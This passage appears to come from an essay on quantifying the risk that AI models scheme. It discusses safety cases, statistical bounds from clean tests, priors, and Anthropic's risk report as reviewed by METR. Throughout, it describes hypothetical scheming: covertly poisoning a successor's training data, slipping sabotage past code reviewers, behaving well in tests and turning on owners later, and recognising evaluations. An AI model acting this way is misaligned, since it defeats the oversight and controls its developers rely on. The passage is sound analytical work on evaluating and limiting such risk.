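P(A) / P(B) = (V_A / V_B) × (d_A / d_B)

V is a group's total probability under the starting distribution, and d is the average factor by which training has raised or lowered the probability of its members. Because V measures volume instead of counting goals, the ratio of two groups' V values doesn't depend on how anyone lists the possible goals. The strictest form of the volume hypothesis sets the ratio of their d values to 1, which Scherlis and Belrose think is probably false for real networks. A weaker form says only that the V ratio matters more than the d ratio. Scherlis and Belrose's results are consistent with the weaker form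 but don't establish it.

Nobody has yet used this method to compare schemers with non-schemers. Even if each scheming network had a small local volume, there might be so many of them that their total volume was large. The experiment with the poisoned network compared only one region with another, so it did not measure such totals. Knowing the share of starting weights from which training produces a schemer would settle the matter. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that future work might estimate such shares by tracing a trained behaviour back to the starting weights that lead to it. One could also train many copies from different seeds and count the schemers, but this would be very expensive for large models and would require a way to recognise a schemer.

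### A bound from the starting weights

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the starting distribution to argue that their proposed AI system, the predictor, would probably be safe. The predictor learns only to estimate how probable statements are, given a fixed body of data, and its training never rewards it for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds any answer that the predictor estimates would raise the odds of a specified harm by too much. They call a predictor dangerous if using it, even with the guardrail, would raise the odds of that harm beyond a set limit, compared with a system that never answers.

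They sort all possible predictors into bands according to their loss, the error score that training tries to reduce. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band under the starting distribution. Let C be the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At any point in training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is then

Σ P(band) × P(dangerous | band) ≤ Σ P(band) × C R = C R

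because the probabilities of the bands sum to one. If R is one in a trillion and training can increase the share at most a thousandfold, the chance is at most one in a billion. If training can increase it a trillionfold, the bound is 1 and says nothing. C plays the same part here as L did when it limited how much more common a context could be in use than in testing. The bound has a similar gap too, since it assumes that training never reaches predictors that had no chance of occurring at the start.

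The mathematics is simple, but showing that C and R are small is hard. For R, Bengio and colleagues rely on a counting argument that points the opposite way from Carlsmith's. To cause a complicated harm, a predictor would have to make many wrong judgements that all supported the same plan, and very few patterns of error do that. Both arguments can be right, because Carlsmith starts with capable models that already pursue goals and asks which goals they have, while Bengio and colleagues ask how many of all the errors a predictor could make amount to a plan.

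They argue that C is small because nothing in the training rewards a predictor for what happens after it answers, so training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident. This is plausible for the system they propose, although they have not yet specified every part of it. The argument doesn't apply to agents trained by rewarding results, which are the models Carlsmith was worried about. The bound also doesn't cover misuse of an honest predictor or harm from its honest mistakes.

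Bengio and colleagues concede that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice. Random starting weights almost never give a low loss, so nobody can estimate R for the bands that matter by sampling networks at random. Bengio and colleagues suggest that red teams instead search for dangerous predictors among networks with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but the claim could still be false if the search found none.

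## Safety cases for a system that has not yet failed

A company deciding whether to use a model can't wait until somebody works out R and C. Railway and nuclear engineers justify such decisions with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI researchers have started to write safety cases for models that might scheme. Nobody has yet seen the catastrophes that worry them most, so they have to argue that the probability is low without any failures to count.

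Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, organise the argument around a product of three factors:

P(scheming causes an unacceptable outcome) = P(can scheme) × P(will scheme | can) × P(causes the outcome | will)

They use "scheming" more broadly than Carlsmith did, to mean any covert, strategic pursuit of goals the developer didn't intend, during or after training. One of their unacceptable outcomes is a model that secretly poisons its successor's training data. This could happen inside the company before any release, so the probability covers the model's whole lifecycle.

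A developer can try to show that any one of the factors is small. The model may not understand its situation well enough to scheme, it may lack the skill to do serious damage, or the company's controls may stop it. Balesni and colleagues consider the science of alignment too young for the main argument to rest on the middle factor. They also warn that numerical estimates would very likely be miscalibrated, and offer the formula mostly as a way to organise the reasoning.

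### What the three factors are probabilities of

Suppose a developer puts the three factors at 1/2, 1/10 and 1/1,000. Their product is 1 in 20,000, but the three numbers are of different kinds.

The 1/2 is a credence rather than a frequency, because a finished model either can scheme or can't, and the developer doesn't know which. Using the frequency in a class of similar models instead would bring back the reference class problem, and the newest model is usually more capable than the others in its class.

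The 1/10 could be a frequency among the models that training might have produced from different seeds. But the developer has one model with one lifecycle, and wants to know whether it will scheme at any point. That is different from how often it schemes, since even a very low rate can make at least one attempt likely over the lifecycle.

The 1/1,000 figure comes closest to something one can count. A red team can tell a model to attempt sabotage in a copy of the company's systems, repeat this thousands of times, and record how often the controls fail. But that frequency is relative to the red team's distribution of attacks, and a model that was really scheming would choose attacks according to its own distribution.

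The product is therefore a credence, even if one of its factors comes from careful measurement. A developer can avoid estimating the two most doubtful factors by assuming the worst and setting both to 1. The controls must then meet the whole target of 1 in 20,000 by themselves. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 60,000 attempted sabotages without a success, instead of 3,000.

### A budget for one company's robots

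Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, drafted a safety case for a fictional company called RobotCorp. It makes robots that work alongside people, and wants a coding agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write some of their software. The main claim is that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. The researchers divide the 1 in 10,000 like a budget:

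| Source of harm | Allowance over three months |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Adding the allowances is safe even if some accidents belong under two headings, because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their chances. But the sum could be too low if a source of harm was left off the list. Barrett and colleagues count this among the open problems, since using the agent may change how employees behave in ways no one can foresee.

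The equal split isn't based on evidence that mistakes and scheming are equally dangerous. The figures are requirements, not estimates, and Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't derived the 1 in 10,000 from anything. Scheming could cause harm through the robots' code or through the agent's direct actions on company systems, but the draft gives the code the full scheming budget of 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the direct actions. The researchers note that they still have to set those allocations.

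If 40,000 companies like RobotCorp each used the agent for three months, they would all be using the same model, so many of them could suffer serious harm from scheming if the model is a schemer, and none would otherwise. A 1 in 40,000 risk therefore need not be a frequency, with one of the 40,000 companies harmed. It could be a 1 in 40,000 credence that the model would harm all of them. The expected number of victims is one in both cases, and RobotCorp's risk is the same, but a government would have to treat a small chance of harm to all 40,000 companies very differently from harm to a single company.

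The figure cannot be tested directly, because under the 3/n rule that would take 120,000 three-month periods without a disaster, or 30,000 years. Each trial would also last longer than three months, since RobotCorp counts harm over the whole life of the robots. The company may also update the model during that time, and the draft requires it to repeat its checks before an updated agent can again add code without approval.

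Parts of the case are much easier to test. The company can plant harmful changes in its code and count how many its reviewers and automated checks catch. For this test, the draft specifies an adversary that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process, and can spread an attack over any number of submissions, but can't tamper with the checks. If the reviewers caught 150 planted changes out of 150, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 1 in 50.

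The robots also have physical limits that no software can override. Suppose these limits fail to prevent serious harm from 1 in 80 of the changes that get past review. One attempt at sabotage would then succeed with probability 1/50 × 1/80, or 1 in 4,000. With a credence of 1 in 10 that the agent attempts sabotage, the total is 1 in 40,000, which equals the allowance. But if a scheming agent made 100 independent attempts, the total would be about 1 in 400. The 1 in 80 also has to hold for the changes that a clever agent would slip past the reviewers, and those may be the changes that the physical limits handle worst.

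The draft originally relied on a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the ability to scheme dangerously. Barrett and colleagues found that this argument didn't transfer well. It depended on Google's own oversight, which customers don't get with the model, and they took its threshold for severe harm to be more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's. They plan to drop the argument and rely on controls instead. Most of the evidence for the controls doesn't exist yet, so they changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more work on their own safety case.

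### How far testing can go

Engineers had this argument about aircraft software in the early 1990s. The usual requirement was a chance of less than one in a billion per hour of a failure that would bring down an airliner. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA asked how long it would take to check such a number. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is one in a billion, the expected wait for the first failure is ten billion hours, or about 1.1 million years. Running 10,000 copies at once would shorten the wait to 114 years.

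Having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote is an obvious shortcut, but it does not shorten the testing needed. If each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and experiments had already shown that separately written versions fail together more often than independence predicts. Measuring how often they fail together would require testing the combined system for as long as a single program. RobotCorp has the same problem with its reviewers and physical limits.

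Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year with a different argument. By their reasoning, if a system has run for some time without failing, a person with no strong prior opinions should believe it has about an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without a failure therefore supports only about an even chance of no failure in the next thousand, which falls far short of demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

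Anyone who believes in such a low failure rate after a feasible test must have largely believed in it beforehand. Suppose an engineer thinks an agent is equally likely to fail once in a million uses or once in a billion, and the agent then completes 60,000 uses without a failure. The chance of this is 94 percent at the higher rate and almost 100 percent at the lower one, so the engineer's credence in the lower rate should rise from 50 to 51.5 percent. Raising it to 99 percent would take about 4.6 million failure-free uses.

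Littlewood and Strigini also considered other evidence, such as careful development and a good record with similar products. They thought all of it useful, but too weak to close a gap of several powers of ten.

### Five answers from one clean test

The engineer's starting view is an example of a prior. After n clean trials, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each possible failure rate p by (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that rate would have passed. If π(p) is the prior, the expected failure rate is

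∫ p (1 − p)ⁿ π(p) dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ π(p) dp

A uniform prior treats all failure rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the expected failure rate is 1/(n + 2), so 60,000 clean trials give an expected rate of 1 in 60,002.

Another prior is uniform in the logarithm of the rate, so that a rate between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 is as likely as one between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000. It needs a lowest possible rate, p_min, because otherwise the weights can't sum to one. For large n and small n × p_min, the expected rate is roughly

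1 / ( n × [ ln(1 / (n p_min)) − 0.58 ] )

If p_min is one in a billion, the bracket comes to about 9.1 and the expected rate is 1 in 550,000.

These answers differ because, as in van Fraassen's cube factory, spreading credence evenly over failure rates does not spread it evenly over their logarithms. Before any test, the uniform prior assigns 99.99 percent credence to failure rates above 1 in 10,000, while the logarithmic prior assigns them 44 percent.

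A third view is that the system might have no way to fail. The table assigns this possibility a probability of 1/2 and spreads the rest uniformly.

| Prior | Expected failure rate after 60,000 clean trials | Chance of a failure in the next million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform in the rate | 1 in 60,000 | 94% |
| Uniform in the logarithm, down to 1 in a million | 1 in 150,000 | 91% |
| Uniform in the logarithm, down to 1 in a billion | 1 in 550,000 | 31% |
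| Uniform in the logarithm, down to 1 in a trillion | 1 in 960,000 | 18% |
| Even odds that it never fails, otherwise uniform | 1 in 3.6 billion | 0.002% |

All five people saw the same test results and did the arithmetic correctly, but one expects a failure within the first million uses and another would be very surprised by one.

The expected rates in the table differ so much because the 60,000 trials produced no failures. With ten failures, they would all be between 1 in 5,400 and 1 in 6,000. So priors matter much less for chatbots that fail a few times in every 100,000 replies, like those OpenAI studied, than for a catastrophe that has never happened.

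### Living with the choice of prior

One response is to argue that a particular prior is right. Jaynes's requirement that the answer not depend on scale favours the logarithmic prior, but it doesn't determine the lowest rate the prior allows, and lowering that rate from one in a million to one in a trillion cuts the expected rate more than sixfold. A developer could instead use the record of earlier systems. If nine out of ten comparable agents had failed less than once in a million uses, it would be sensible to start by giving the next one a 90% chance of doing the same. This is probably the best approach for ordinary software faults, but for scheming there are few comparable systems, and nobody can be sure which of them were schemers.

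Another approach is to keep a whole set of priors and report the most pessimistic result. In conservative Bayesian inference, a version developed by Littlewood, Strigini and others, the assessor commits to only one or two statements, such as being 90 percent confident that the failure rate is at most one in a million, and keeps every prior that fits them.

Before testing, the worst of these priors puts the remaining 10 percent on a system that always fails, so the expected failure rate could be as high as 10 percent. But 60,000 clean trials rule such a system out. The worst prior is now one that puts the 10 percent on a failure rate of about 1 in 55,000, because a system with that rate still has a fair chance of passing the test and a much higher rate would probably have been caught. Under that prior, the expected failure rate after the clean trials is about 1 in 600,000.

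This result looks surprisingly good for a pessimistic method because 90 percent confidence was already a strong claim. (The logarithmic prior down to one in a billion gives only 33 percent credence to rates that low.) With 50 percent confidence, the worst case is about 1 in 180,000. The method's main advantage is that critics know exactly which statement to dispute.

The statistician Peter Walley, who developed much of the theory of imprecise probability, preferred to report a range of probabilities. One of his models treats a prior as a small number of imaginary trials, say two, and lets anywhere from none to both of them be failures. After 60,000 real trials without a failure, the expected failure rate lies between 0 and 2/60,002, or about 1 in 30,000. The top of that range is twice the answer from the uniform prior, which amounts to imagining one failure and one success. The bottom stays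 at zero, which is reasonable because a test without failures can't show that the rate is above zero. But someone has to choose the number of imaginary trials, and with no limit on that number, the range would run from 0 to 1 however long the test.

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a third approach, in which a separate system checks each action before an agent takes it. The system looks for a cautious but plausible hypothesis about the world, one that predicts a high chance of harm and still has a reasonable share of the credence. It uses the chance of harm under that hypothesis, rather than an average over all hypotheses, and blocks the action if that chance is too high.

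Their justification is that evidence rarely counts heavily against the truth. If the true hypothesis is on the list and starts with credence w, then for any δ between 0 and 1

P( its credence ever falls to δw or below ) ≤ δ

Suppose the true hypothesis starts with a credence of 1 percent, and δ is 5 percent. Then there is at least a 95 percent chance that its credence always stays above 1 in 2,000. A checker that considers every hypothesis above that level will therefore probably include the true one, in which case its highest estimate of the chance of misbehavior will be at least as high as the true chance.

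Suppose an assessor gives 99 percent credence to the hypothesis that an agent never fails and 1 percent to the hypothesis that it fails once in 100,000 uses. After 60,000 trials without a failure, the credence in the worse hypothesis has fallen only to about 0.55 percent. Averaging over both hypotheses gives a failure rate of roughly 1 in 18 million, but the cautious rule uses 1 in 100,000.

The rule is harder to accept if one of the hypotheses is that the agent behaves perfectly in tests and turns on its owners later. Such an agent passes every test, so clean results never lower the credence in that hypothesis. If the credence starts at 1 percent, the rule will block deployment unless somebody finds another kind of evidence, for example by examining the model's internals. That seems right if 1 percent was a reasonable prior. But the rule would be paralysing if anyone could add a frightening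 story to the list of hypotheses and give it 1 percent. The argument about priors therefore becomes an argument about which hypotheses to include.

### Whether to act on such numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to sceptics by pointing to a reference class of past cases or by deriving it from a well-tested theory, as astronomers can for asteroid impacts. For extinction caused by AI there is neither, so forecasters rely on personal judgement, and putting a number on that judgement makes it look more solid than it is.

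Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on ordinary questions doesn't show that a forecaster can tell a 1 in 100 risk from a 1 in 10,000 one, since checking that would take a huge number of forecasts about rare events. They argue that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a guess doesn't qualify. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates. They were writing about extinction, but RobotCorp's estimate of a 1 in 40,000 chance of scheming has no reference class either.

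A Bayesian would answer that a company's decision implies a probability even if the company refuses to state one. Suppose RobotCorp expects the agent to earn it $100,000 in three months, and the only harm at stake is a $10 million loss. If it deploys the agent to make money, it is acting as if the chance of that loss is below 1 in 100, and if it declines because of the danger, it is acting as if the chance is higher. Stating the number at least lets others argue with it. Hájek pointed out that frequencies also depend on judgement, because someone has to choose the reference class.

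The reply shows that some credence is unavoidable, but not that a precise one is worth much. In the example, the company only has to decide whether the probability is above or below 1 in 100, and people who would never agree on a figure might agree on that. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection seems right when the decision depends on the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 and only a prior supports either figure.

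Stating risks as numbers also lets a regulator roughly check the people who produce them. If a regulator accepted 1,000 unrelated safety cases, each correctly claiming a risk of disaster below 1 in 10,000, the chance of even one disaster would be at most about 10 percent. Ten disasters would show that the claimed risks were far too low. This check works only for harms that a society can survive several times.

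### What "low" meant at Anthropic

Anthropic mostly grades its claims in words rather than numbers. In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, says that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". It rates the overall risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". According to a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the previous rating was "very low", so the risk had gone up.

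"Low" here describes a credence about catastrophic harm from particular models under one company's safeguards, with frequencies used only as supporting evidence. For the "very unlikely" claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the models in question, and its tests of them. The earlier models are a small reference class. Even if ten of them had all been sound, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of unsound ones would be 26 percent. Combining the four lines of evidence can justify more confidence than any one of them, but less so if they share a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

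METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not evidence that Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training worked. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

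A reviewer can consistently accept a conclusion and reject the evidence for it. Suppose the reviewer starts out 90 percent sure that the risk is low, then reads a reassuring report that would appear 95 percent of the time if the risk were low and 80 percent of the time if it were high. The reviewer should now be 91 percent sure, with nearly all of that confidence coming from the prior.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

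METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, reviewing a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without major incidents. A few weeks without major incidents make a high failure rate less likely but are too short a period to show that the rate is tiny. In May, METR (2026) accepted that the risk from models automating research was very low, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't establish this.

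Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks it is too early to talk of verifying such claims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that companies' claims are too imprecise to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, so that readers can judge it. She also doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even a few months ahead, because AI systems might suddenly start to improve themselves much faster.

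A risk rating that depends on a model's limited capabilities may not hold for a more capable model. In the formula of Balesni and colleagues, suppose the chance that a model can scheme is 1/100 and the other two factors are 1/2 and 1/10, so the total risk is 1 in 2,000. If a new model can certainly scheme and nothing else changes, the risk becomes 1 in 20. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models as low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.
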